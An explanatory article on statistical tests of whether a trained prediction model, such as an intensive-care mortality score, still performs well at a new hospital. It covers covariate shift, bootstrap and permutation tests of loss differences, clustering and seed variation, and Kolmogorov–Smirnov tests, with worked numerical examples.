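# Statistical tests of whether a trained model works in a new domain

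## What does it mean to test a model in a new domain?

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case, called inputs, to predict an outcome that is not yet known. Developers fit the model to data from one population, but people often apply it in another, such as a different hospital, another country or a later year. Statistical tests help them judge from a limited sample whether the predictions still hold there.

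Suppose hospital A has trained a risk score on its own intensive care records. The score uses age, blood pressure, laboratory values and similar data to estimate the probability that a patient will die during the stay. Hospital B, whose patients are older, wants to use the same score. The source domain is the population used to train the model, here hospital A's patients. The target domain is the population in which someone means to use the model, here hospital B's patients.

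Models often perform worse at a new hospital. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) had tested the model at a hospital outside the training data. The reviewers compared results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At the new hospitals, AUROC fell by 0.037 on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%.

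A model's performance can vary considerably with patients' age. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong public hospitals, a mortality model's AUROC fell from 0.94 among patients aged 16 to 25 to 0.84 among those over 85. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that when a clinical model was moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC dropped by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older, while results for younger patients were mixed.

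### How two domains can differ

Let $x$ denote a patient's inputs and $y$ the outcome. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs differs between the two domains, $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$, but the distribution of the outcome given the inputs is the same, $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$. For example, hospital B has more 80-year-olds than hospital A, but an 80-year-old with a given set of readings is equally likely to die in either hospital. The distribution of the outcome given the inputs can also differ. If hospital B starts treatment later or its staff record a diagnosis differently, patients with identical records may have different risks of death in the two hospitals. Both kinds of change can occur together.

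Inputs differ greatly between real hospitals. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* describes classifiers trained to predict from clinical variables which of two hospitals a patient came from. Their mean AUROC was 0.94. If the populations had been alike, the classifiers could have done no better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5.

It is harder to know whether the outcome given the inputs stays fixed. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping that requirement from the definition of covariate shift, because an unmeasured factor may affect both inputs and outcome. For example, if nobody records frailty, hospital B's older patients may be frailer than hospital A's at the same recorded values. This is a fair point about how often pure covariate shift occurs, but most authors keep the narrower definition.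 It is also more useful for testing, because several methods are valid only if the outcome given the inputs has not changed.

### Loss and risk

A loss is the penalty for one prediction. For a numerical outcome, such as length of stay, it might be the squared error $(y - f(x))^2$ or the absolute error $|y - f(x)|$, where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction. For a yes-or-no prediction the usual choice is the zero–one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is the average loss over a whole domain:

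$$R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_T[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

and likewise $R_S(f)$ for the source. With zero–one loss, the risk is simply the error rate. (AUROC is not a risk in this sense, since it compares patients in pairs and does not average a penalty over single patients. Tests for it need different formulas.)

Nobody can observe the risk directly. Hospital B can only average the loss over the patients it has, and a different few hundred patients would have given a different average. De Vassimon Manela, Yang and Evans point out in *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference* (2024) that neither a mean squared error of 5 in a new domain nor an error of 1 settles whether a model generalises. Published comparisons often ignore the uncertainty in these averages. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), an analysis of 347 papers, describes a widespread practice of printing the best average in bold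 with no measure of uncertainty.

### From an average to a test

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that is correct for 85% of patients in one hospital and 83% in another. Whether the gap of two percentage points is noise depends on the number of patients, which can't be worked out from the two averages.

A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, the claim under test, which here is that the two error rates are equal. The analyst then chooses a test statistic, a number that grows as the data depart from that claim. A natural choice is the observed gap between the error rates divided by its standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance alone. With $n$ patients from each hospital and a pooled error rate of 16%, the standard error is about $\sqrt{2 \times 0.16 \times 0.84 / n}$. The p-value is the probability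 of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

Suppose the algorithm is tested on 200 patients from each hospital and gets 30 wrong at one and 34 at the other. The standard error of the difference is 3.7 points and the p-value is about 0.59. This means that if the hospitals had equal error rates, more than half of such comparisons would show a gap at least this large. Now suppose it is tested on 5,000 patients from each and gets 750 and 850 wrong. The error rates are still 15% and 17%, but the standard error is 0.7 points and the p-value is about 0.006.

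To turn a p-value into a decision, the analyst fixes a cut-off in advance, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and the cut-off limits how often this happens over many uses of the test. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis, and it depends on how far the hypothesis is from the truth. If the error rate really rises from 15% to 20%, a test with 200 patients per hospital has a power of only about 26%, so it will miss the increase roughly three times in four. A test with 5,000 patients per hospital will almost never miss the increase.

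*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations of these statistics. A p-value of 0.006 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 0.6% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that the hypothesis is true. The calculation also makes other assumptions. If hospital B counted each readmission as a new patient, or tried six measures of accuracy and reported the one with the smallest p-value, the p-value could be small even if the hospitals did not differ.

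Failing to reject a null hypothesis of equality does not show equality, because conventional p-value analysis can only provide evidence against the null hypothesis, never for it (Halsey, 2025, *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*). A non-significant result may arise because there is no meaningful difference, or because there is one and the sample is too small or too variable to reveal it (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). In the comparison with 200 patients per hospital, the p-value is 0.59, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in error rate (roughly, the range of changes that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject) runs from 5 percentage points better to 9 worse. A hospital that read this p-value as "no difference" would be ignoring the possibility that the algorithm makes 9 more mistakes per hundred patients.

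Taking a non-significant result to mean "no effect" is a common mistake, even among people with statistical training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reports research on Australian university students in which 39% of those shown significance tests made this mistake, compared with 13% of those shown confidence intervals.

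The opposite mistake is to treat every rejection as a reason for alarm. With 5,000 patients per hospital, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points worse. The deterioration is probably real, but the p-value has no bearing on whether it should stop anyone from using the algorithm, which is a medical question.

### Four null hypotheses

The claim that a model generalises is too vague to test. At least four different null hypotheses could express this claim or its denial, and rejecting each one means something different.

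| Null hypothesis | In symbols | What a rejection would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal risk in both domains | $R_T(f) = R_S(f)$ | The average loss differs. It may be higher or lower in the target domain, and the difference may be tiny. |
| Risk worse by at least a margin $\delta$ | $R_T(f) \geq R_S(f) + \delta$ | Any loss of performance is smaller than $\delta$. This is evidence in the model's favour. |
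| Equal distribution of errors | $Y - f(X)$ has the same distribution in both domains | The errors differ in some respect: their centre, their spread or their extremes. The average loss may still be the same. |
| Correct predicted distribution in the target domain | $\hat F(y \mid x) = P_T(Y \leq y \mid x)$ | The probabilities that the model assigns to outcomes are wrong in the target domain. They may have been wrong in the source domain too. |

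The margin is the largest acceptable loss of performance, and the analyst has to fix it in advance. If the null hypothesis is that the loss exceeds the margin, the hospital presumes the score unacceptable until the data show otherwise. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, presume the reverse. Their null hypothesis is that the target risk exceeds the source risk by no more than a tolerance, and rejecting it sets off a warning. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, do the same with a running average of the risk over time. The choice matters most when data are scarce, because a hospital with few cases will seldom be able to reject either null hypothesis. The absence of a warning is then only weak evidence that the score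 is acceptable.

A model can have the same risk in two domains even if its errors are distributed differently. For example, a model that predicts length of stay could be off by exactly two days for every patient in hospital A, but exactly right for half of the patients in hospital B and off by four days for the rest. A ward manager would notice the difference, but the mean absolute error is two days in both hospitals.

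A model can predict the correct distribution in two hospitals and still have a different risk in each. Suppose the mortality score gives every patient the true probability of death for someone with those inputs, in both hospitals. Some patients have a 5% chance of dying and the others 40%. Staff predict a death only when the score exceeds 50%, so they predict survival for everybody and are wrong about those who die. If nine in ten of hospital A's patients belong to the 5% group, the risk there, measured as the error rate, is 8.5%. If hospital B's patients divide evenly between the groups, its error rate is 22.5%. With enough patients, a test of equal risk will reject because hospital B's patients are harder to predict, even though the score needs no repair. A score can also have the same risk in both hospitals while giving wrong probabilities in each.

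### One trained model, or the method that produced it

So far the model has been a fixed predictor, meaning one trained model with frozen parameters. Hospital B is considering only this score, so its question is about $R_T(f)$ for this $f$. A researcher who proposes a new way of training risk scores is instead studying a learning procedure, which yields a different model on each training sample. The risk of the procedure is the average risk of these models over possible training samples.

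*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) sets out the distinction for a single domain $P$. In the paper, $\hat f_n$ is the model that a procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces from $n$ cases, and $R_P(\hat f_n)$ is that model's risk. The risk of the procedure is the expected value $R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}[R_P(\hat f_n)]$. If the procedure would give error rates of 12%, 15% and 21% on three equally likely training samples, its risk is 16%, which understates the error rate for a hospital that has bought the third model.

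Papers often confuse whether a trained model works with whether the training procedure works. Luo and Barber observe that a paper may claim that logistic regression performs well on some problem and support the claim with a holdout set, that is, cases kept out of training. A holdout set of moderate size works well for measuring a model, but it measures only the particular model that one training run produced. Luo and Barber prove a limit on any test of the procedure that treats the training code as a black box, running it and looking at the results without analysing how it works. Such a test has little power unless the number of available cases is many times $n$. The limit remains even if the procedure is assumed to be stable, so that small changes in the training data change the model little, except where the fitted models hardly vary at all.

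When data are scarce, analysts can simulate as many training samples as they like. In each round, De Vassimon Manela and colleagues refit the model on a new simulated sample from the source domain and compare its estimates for the target domain with a known true value. Their test therefore evaluates the learning procedure in the simulated setting, and a hospital cannot use it to determine how one finished score will perform.

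### Which data the target domain offers

A label is the observed outcome of a case, here whether the patient died. If hospital B has run the score on past patients and has their labels, it can directly test any of the four null hypotheses for a fixed predictor. The main constraint is the number of patients.

Hospital B often has only the inputs, because its patients' outcomes are not yet known. It can then check whether its inputs differ from hospital A's, but none of the four null hypotheses concerns inputs alone, so testing them without labels requires a further assumption. One is covariate shift. Another is that the model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, which Zhang and colleagues regard as difficult to validate. Their method avoids the second assumption by requiring a few true labels at every step, which it uses to correct a larger number of outcomes that a model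 has filled in.

Sometimes developers have no data from the new hospital because it has not opened or will not share its records. They can then check how well the score worked in other hospitals, or simulate a population like the one they expect. The results apply to the new hospital only to the extent that its patients resemble those studied or simulated.

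## How does the bootstrap give a p-value for a difference in prediction error?

When hospital B has labels for some past patients, it can test the null hypothesis of equal risk by comparing the model's average loss on those patients with its average loss on hospital A's patients. For error rates, a standard error formula and the normal distribution are usually enough. Other losses, such as the number of days by which a predicted length of stay was wrong, can have long tails and different spreads in the two hospitals, so the normal distribution may approximate the test statistic's distribution poorly. The bootstrap instead uses simulation to estimate how large the statistic tends to be by chance alone. The analyst draws new samples from the observed losses and recomputes the statistic on each.

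Hospital A's losses must come from a holdout set. A model's losses on its training cases are usually too low, so using them would make the model look worse at hospital B than it is.

### The procedure

Let $\bar\ell_S$ and $\bar\ell_T$ be the mean losses in the source and target samples, $s_S$ and $s_T$ their standard deviations, and $n_S$ and $n_T$ the numbers of cases. Hospital B wants to know whether the loss is higher there, so the test is one-sided. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives a two-sample bootstrap test that works as follows when applied to losses:

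1. Divide the difference in mean loss by its standard error:
$$t_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\bar\ell_T - \bar\ell_S}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_T^2/n_T}}.$$
2. Subtract each sample's own mean from its losses. Both samples now have a mean of zero, so they satisfy the null hypothesis, but each keeps its own spread and shape.
3. Draw $n_S$ losses with replacement from the recentred source sample and $n_T$ from the recentred target sample. Some losses will appear several times and others not at all.
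4. Compute the same statistic on these resampled losses, using their own means and standard deviations. Call it $t^*$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 $B$ times, and compute
$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t^* \geq t_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Skipping the recentring can remove almost all of the test's power. Hall and Wilson (1991), in *Two Guidelines for Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing*, show this with 20 temperature readings that averaged 454.6°C. Their null hypothesis was a true mean of 440°C, which is 14.6 degrees lower. They first resampled the readings and measured how far each resample's mean was from 440. The 5% cut-off was 21.0 degrees, so the observed gap of 14.6 was not significant. This happened because the resample means clustered around 454.6, about as far from 440 as the observed mean. When Hall and Wilson measured distances from 454.6 instead, the cut-off fell to 7.4 degrees and the test rejected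 the null hypothesis. The test without recentring gets worse as the null hypothesis gets further from the truth, and its power eventually falls to the significance level or below.

Derumigny, Galanis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bootstrapping not under the null?* that, for a wide class of tests, resampling the original data without altering it also works, as long as the bootstrap statistic measures departures from the distribution that produced the resamples. Here, the analyst leaves the losses as they are and subtracts the observed difference, $\bar\ell_T - \bar\ell_S$, from each resampled difference. This gives the same $t^*$ as altering the data.

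Hall and Wilson's other guideline is to studentise each resampled difference by dividing it by a standard error computed from the same resample. This has little direct effect on power, but it brings the type I error closer to the chosen level because the spread of a studentised difference hardly depends on the unknown variances that affect the spread of a raw one. Hall and Wilson make an exception for quantities whose standard error is hard to estimate well, such as a ratio of two means. An analyst who tests the ratio $R_T/R_S$ instead of the difference may run into this problem.

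### Why the p-value is never zero

The formula in step 5 has a 1 in both the numerator and the denominator because it counts the observed statistic as one of $B + 1$ statistics. Phipson and Smyth (2010) derive it in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* for tests that simulate data under the null hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the observed statistic is one more draw from the distribution that produced the simulated ones, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. The number of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $B$. If this number is $k$, the p-value is the probability of getting $k$ or fewer, which is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. With $B = 999$, the smallest possible p-value is $1/1000 = 0.001$.

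Many programs compute $k/B$ instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth show that the type I error at a cut-off of $\alpha$ is then $(\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1)/(B+1)$, where $\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor$ is $B\alpha$ rounded down. At a cut-off of 5%, this is 9.5% for $B = 20$ and 5.1% for $B = 1{,}000$. An excess of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters in a single test, but it can invalidate the results of a large set of tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if none differs between the groups, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them.

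For the bootstrap, this ranking argument is only approximate, because the resamples come from an estimate of the null distribution. More resamples do not improve that estimate. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) bounds the error of bootstrap confidence intervals for a finite number of resamples. The remaining error depends on how closely the bootstrap distribution matches the true one, and so on the amount of data. For a one-sided interval, validity requires only $B \geq 1/\alpha - 1$, or 19 resamples at the 5% level. A larger $B$ still helps, because the result then depends less on which resamples are drawn.

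### A worked example

Suppose hospital A has 400 held-out losses with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and hospital B has 100 with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2}{400} + \frac{1.5^2}{100}} = 0.158,$$

so $t_{\text{obs}} = 0.25/0.158 = 1.58$. If $t^*$ were normally distributed, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.057.

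The actual bootstrap p-value also depends on the shape of the loss distribution. Losses are usually skewed to the right, with many small errors and a few large ones. If hospital B's losses are skewed this way, large values of $t^*$ will be rarer than under the normal distribution, and the p-value will be lower than 0.057. The number of resamples also matters when the p-value is this close to 0.05. If infinitely many resamples would give 0.057, p-values from runs with $B = 999$ will vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.007, and roughly one in six will fall below 0.05. With $B = 9{,}999$, the standard deviation is about 0.002.

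The approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in mean loss runs from −0.06 to 0.56, so the average loss could be more than 50% higher in hospital B. More data from hospital A would hardly narrow the interval, because even unlimited cases from there would only reduce the standard error from 0.158 to 0.150. Adding 100 patients from hospital B would reduce it to 0.117.

### How a permutation test differs

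A permutation test pools the 500 losses, shuffles the labels "source" and "target" among them, and recomputes the difference in means after each shuffle. Shuffling makes sense if the labels are irrelevant, so the null hypothesis is that losses have the same distribution in both domains. The recentred bootstrap tests only whether the mean losses are equal.

Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, show what happens when the means are equal but the distributions are not. After shuffling, each group behaves like a sample from a mixture of the two populations. In the example, the mixture is four-fifths source and one-fifth target, so its variance is about $0.8 \times 1.0^2 + 0.2 \times 1.5^2 = 1.25$. The permutation test therefore acts as though the standard error were

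$$\sqrt{1.25\left(\frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{100}\right)} = 0.125.$$

The observed difference is now 2.0 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.023. The test underestimates the noise because most of the losses it draws for the small target group come from hospital A, where losses vary less.

The permutation test that gave 0.023 has the wrong error rate for testing whether average loss is higher. With these sample sizes and standard deviations, it would reject at the 5% level about 9.7% of the time when the mean losses were equal. If the standard deviations were swapped, it would reject only about 1.9% of the time and would often miss a real deterioration. For a difference in means, this problem disappears in large samples if the two variances or the two sample sizes are equal.

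Studentising the permutation test fixes most of this. Chung and Romano prove that the studentised test's type I error equals the chosen level at any sample size when the distributions are identical, and approaches it in large samples when only the means are equal. In the example, the studentised test's p-value would also be near 0.057. In simulations in *Randomization Inference* (2024), the unstudentised test rejects too often and the studentised one about as often as it should. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) reports that without studentising, a two-sided test can too often lead analysts to conclude that the wrong group has the higher mean.

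The condition "in large samples" is important. Chung and Romano also simulated tests of equal medians, using two normal populations with the same median but different variances. With samples of 13 and 21, the studentised test at the 5% level rejected 14.6% of the time, hardly better than the unstudentised test's 15.2%. With 401 cases in each sample, the studentised test rejected 5.3% of the time and the unstudentised test 22.5%.

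*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) describes bootstrap tests as generally less accurate than permutation tests. For a simple comparison of mean losses between independent patients, the studentised permutation test is probably the better choice, because it has an exact guarantee in at least one case and the bootstrap has none.

### Test cases, training samples and seeds

The bootstrap described so far resamples patients but keeps the model fixed, which is appropriate for hospital B because it is testing one finished score. A researcher who is testing a learning procedure also has to account for variation from the training sample and the seed. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so it determines things like a neural network's initial parameters and the order in which it processes the training cases.

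| What the analyst redraws | Variation captured | Subject of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases, with the model frozen | Test cases | This trained model |
| Training runs with different seeds, on the same training and test data | Training seed | The procedure with this training sample, on these test cases |
| Training runs and test cases | Training seed and test cases | The procedure with this training sample, in both domains |
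| Training samples, fitting a new model to each | Training sample, and the seed if it changes too | The procedure, on these test cases |

To capture all three, an analyst also has to redraw the test cases in the last scheme. The new training samples can come from fresh data, resampling the original training set, or a simulation.

Ignoring variation due to the seed can make results look far more certain than they are. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated comparisons of two training methods with equal true AUROC, where the seed alone gave each method's AUROC a standard deviation of 0.01. When they resampled only the test items, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, however many runs there were. A larger test set cannot solve this, because it reduces only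 the variation due to test items.

Knopov and Shvai also tried a two-level bootstrap, which resamples both runs and test items. With the same seed variation, its intervals contained the true difference 83.5% of the time with two runs per method and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight. Coverage is low with two runs because resampling $n$ values shrinks the estimated variance of their mean by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, which is one half when $n = 2$. When the seed mattered little, the intervals were too wide and contained the true difference 98% to 100% of the time.

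These simulations compared training methods, not domains, but the bootstrap can be adapted to compare domains. The researcher scores every run in both domains and resamples whole runs, so that each run's source and target losses stay together. A seed that produces a poor model will probably raise the loss in both domains, and keeping the losses paired prevents this shared variation from being mistaken for a difference between the domains.

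### Patients from the same hospital

So far we have treated the losses as independent. This is usually wrong if the target domain is a whole country and the test cases come from several of its hospitals. Patients in one hospital share its staff, equipment and recording habits, so a model that does badly for one patient is more likely to do badly for others there.

Suppose 20 hospitals supply 100 patients each, 2,000 in all, and the intra-hospital correlation of the losses is 0.05. This means that 5% of the variance in losses comes from differences between hospitals. With $m$ patients per hospital and a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size, or number of independent cases that would estimate the mean loss equally well, is

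$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{2000}{1 + 99 \times 0.05} \approx 336.$$

A bootstrap that redraws individual patients would treat the sample as 2,000 independent cases, and its standard error would be too small by a factor of about 2.4. More patients from the same hospitals would add little, since the effective sample size cannot exceed $20/0.05 = 400$. If the 2,000 patients came from 100 hospitals with 20 patients each, the effective sample size would be about 1,026.

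Cluster resampling allows for this. In each round, the analyst draws 20 hospitals with replacement and takes all the patients from each one drawn. The analyst must also compute the standard error from the variation between hospitals. *A Nonparametric Test of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects under Interference* (2024) uses this kind of procedure, a studentised cluster bootstrap with the null hypothesis imposed, but its p-value formula leaves out the added 1.

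Which unit to redraw depends on the population the conclusion is about. If the conclusion is only about hospital B's patients, the bootstrap can redraw patients, keeping each patient's stays together. Data from hospital B alone cannot support a claim about hospitals in general, because they give no information about how much hospitals differ. With only two or three hospitals, the cluster bootstrap understates the variance, as the two-level bootstrap does with two or three training runs.

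### When the bootstrap fails

Hemerik notes that the type I error of a bootstrap test is guaranteed only to approach the chosen level as the sample grows, and only for some tests. Loh and Zheng (2009), in *On Bootstrap Tests of Hypotheses*, studied one- and two-sample problems with normal and exponential data. They found that the size of the test depended on the test statistic and was usually above the chosen level, even in the limit of large samples. In some special cases the test rejected every time. Size is the highest type I error over all populations that satisfy the null hypothesis, so keeping it at the chosen level is a stricter requirement than controlling the error in any one population.

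The bootstrap can understate uncertainty in small samples because it only redraws from the observed data. If a model makes no mistakes on 30 patients, it makes none in any resample, so the bootstrap estimates an error rate of zero with no uncertainty. Yet a model that is wrong for 5% of patients has a more than one in five chance of making no mistakes on 30 patients.

Heavy-tailed losses can cause the same problem in much larger samples. Suppose the mean loss in the source domain is 1, and that in the target domain 999 patients in 1,000 have losses that average 1 while the remaining one has a loss of 251. The target risk is then 1.25, which is 25% higher than the source risk. But about 90% of samples of 100 target patients will include nobody with the large loss, and resampling cannot draw a loss that isn't in the sample. The standard theory for a mean, including Chung and Romano's for permutation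 tests, assumes that the losses have a finite variance. Finite-sample results often need stronger assumptions. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (Maillard and Saumard, 2026) bounds how far certain bootstrap quantities stray from their expected values, but only for functions with a bounded range. Zero–one loss is bounded, but squared error generally isn't. An analyst can cap large losses to meet this condition, but the test then applies to the capped loss and may miss the errors that matter most.

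*Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) proves that its bootstrap test, which randomly flips signs, keeps the type I error at or below the chosen level for any sample size. Like the permutation test's guarantee, this one holds only if the two distributions are identical, which is a stronger null hypothesis than equal average loss.

Losses can also depend on each other over time. If a model predicts a hospital's daily admissions, a bad week will produce several large errors in a row. Redrawing single days breaks up these runs and makes the average loss look more precise than it is. *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (2025) develops a bootstrap test of a difference in means for such data. The test also imposes the null hypothesis and allows the two series to have different variability.

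Resampling the final losses, as the bootstrap does, cannot correct for using the test data to choose the model, because it treats the chosen model as fixed and leaves out the selection. Suppose hospital B tries ten models on the same 100 patients and then tests the one with the lowest average loss. If all ten have the same true risk and their averages vary independently with a standard error of 0.15, the chosen model's average will be about 0.23 below its true risk. This would offset almost all of the deterioration of 0.25 in the worked example. The bias is smaller in practice, because the models are tested on the same patients and their averages tend to rise and fall together. Hospital B can avoid the problem by choosing the model on one set of patients and testing it on another.

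## What does a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test show about prediction errors?

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of prediction errors in the two domains, so it can detect large changes in the errors even when the average loss stays the same. Its null hypothesis is that the errors have the same distribution in both domains. But it often misses a moderate rise in the average error, and it hardly responds to rare, enormous errors.

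### The statistic and its critical values

The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the errors, $F(x)$, is the share of errors at or below $x$. In a sample of $n$ errors, the empirical CDF $\hat F(x)$ is a staircase that rises by $1/n$ at each observed error. With $n$ errors from the source domain and $m$ from the target domain, the two-sample KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two staircases:

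$$D_{n,m} = \max_x |\hat F_S(x) - \hat F_T(x)|.$$

The one-sample statistic compares one staircase with a distribution $F_0$ that the analyst specifies in advance, such as the error distribution in a model's documentation:

$$D_n = \sup_x |\hat F_T(x) - F_0(x)|.$$

The largest gap occurs at an observed error or just before it, so we can find it by sorting the errors and comparing $F_0$ at the $i$-th one with both $i/n$ and $(i-1)/n$, as *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026) explains. If hospital B uses a normal distribution for $F_0$ and estimates its mean and spread from the same errors, the gap tends to be too small and the usual critical values are wrong. The one-sample test can also check a model's predicted distributions, after a transformation that should make the outcomes uniform if those distributions are correct.

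The two-sample statistic depends only on the order of the pooled errors, as Viehmann (2021) notes in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values for the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*. If the errors are continuous and the null hypothesis is true, the distribution of $D_{n,m}$ is therefore the same whatever the shape of the error distribution. In large samples it follows the Kolmogorov distribution:

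$$P\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{nm}{n+m}}\; D_{n,m} \leq x\right) \to 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{k-1} e^{-2k^2x^2}.$$

The first term of the sum is nearly all of it at the values that matter. Setting $2e^{-2x^2} = 0.05$ gives $x = 1.358$, so the 5% critical values are

$$\frac{1.358}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{(one sample)}, \qquad 1.358\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}} \quad \text{(two samples)}.$$

With 500 cases per domain, the two-sample critical value is 0.086. Even between identical domains, the observed distance is never zero in practice and averages about 0.055.

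### Small samples and ties

For small samples, the analyst can get an exact p-value by repeatedly shuffling the domain labels and recomputing the KS statistic, as *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) describes. Shuffling is valid here because the null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. A permutation test of equal means can be invalid because distributions with the same mean can still differ in other ways, such as variance.

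Suppose a model's absolute errors are 1, 2 and 4 days for three patients in hospital A and 3, 5 and 6 days for three in hospital B. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two hospitals' cumulative distributions of errors, which here is 2/3. There are 20 ways to divide the six errors into two groups of three, and 12 of them give a gap of at least 2/3, so the p-value is 0.6. If all of B's errors had been larger than all of A's, the p-value would have been 2/20, or 0.1. That is the smallest p-value possible with three patients per hospital, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level with samples this small.

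Larger samples have too many divisions to list, but a program can count them. Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev (2026), in *Efficient exact calculation of p-values of the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Kuiper tests*, represent each division as a path across a grid. The path steps right for each source error and up for each target error. The p-value is the share of paths on which the gap reaches the observed distance, and a recurrence computes it one grid point at a time. Their software calculates p-values to at least 14 correct digits for samples with a combined total of up to 100,000 errors.

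The Kolmogorov distribution assumes continuous data, so its p-values are too large when the data are discrete and contain ties, as *Nested sampling cross-checks using order statistics* (2020) notes for the one-sample test. The extreme case is zero–one loss, where every loss is 0 or 1 and the KS distance is just the difference between the two error rates. With 500 cases per domain and a true error rate of 16%, the standard error of this difference is 2.3 percentage points, so an ordinary test rejects at a gap of about 4.5 points. The Kolmogorov critical value is 8.6 points, so a test that used it would have a type I error of about 0.02% instead of 5% and would miss most real deteriorations. Permutation p-values remain valid with ties, and the grid method computes them exactly by checking the gap only after each whole group of equal errors.

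### When the average error rises by 20%

Suppose the absolute errors follow an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1 in the source domain and 1.2 in the target domain. The true gap between the CDFs is $e^{-x/1.2} - e^{-x}$. It is largest at $x = 1.09$, where 40.2% of target errors and 33.5% of source errors are larger than $x$. The KS distance is therefore 0.067.

With 500 cases per domain, the true KS distance is below the critical value of 0.086. The critical value falls to the true distance only at about 820 cases per domain. With 500, the test still has a power of roughly 60%, because noise pushes the observed distance above the true one. A two-sided test on the means has a power of about 80% with the same data, since the difference of 0.2 is 2.9 times its standard error.

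The KS test loses power here because it uses only the largest gap between the two cumulative error distributions, even though target errors tend to be larger across the whole range. If the hospital wants to know whether the average loss has risen, it should test the average loss.

Maillard and Saumard recently proved that the permutation KS test has at least a chosen level of power in finite samples once the true distance exceeds a bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but this guarantee is far too cautious for planning a study. For a 5% test with 80% power and $n$ cases in each domain, the bound is roughly $20/\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ is large. With 500 cases per domain, their full condition requires a distance slightly above 1, which is impossible. Guaranteed detection of a distance of 0.1 would take about 42,000 cases per domain. A similar argument for the ordinary large-sample critical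 value guarantees 80% power at a distance of about 0.2 with 500 cases per domain. The rate is still useful for planning, since it implies that halving the detectable distance takes about four times as many cases.

### When a few errors are enormous

Now suppose that 99% of target cases have the same error distribution as the source and the other 1% have enormous errors. If $H$ is the CDF of the enormous errors, then $F_T = 0.99F_S + 0.01H$, and the gap is

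$$|F_S(x) - F_T(x)| = 0.01\,|F_S(x) - H(x)| \leq 0.01.$$

The KS distance cannot exceed 0.01 however large these errors are. The critical value falls to 0.01 only when each domain has about 37,000 cases, and a target sample of that size would contain about 370 enormous errors. If each is 1,000 times the source average, the mean risk in the target domain is about 11 times that in the source.

A small KS distance limits the change in risk only if the loss is bounded. If every loss lies between 0 and $M$, the difference in risk is at most $M$ times the KS distance, because the difference cannot exceed the area between the two CDFs of the loss. For example, if absolute errors are capped at 30 days and the KS distance is 0.01, the mean absolute error can change by at most 0.3 days.

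The test on means does better in this example, but by less than one might expect. A sample of 500 target cases will contain about five enormous errors. These raise both the mean and its standard error, so the test statistic is about $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ whether they are 1,000 or 1,000,000 times the usual size. Counting the errors above a limit fixed in advance is about as effective, since five in the target sample and none in the source sample gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03.

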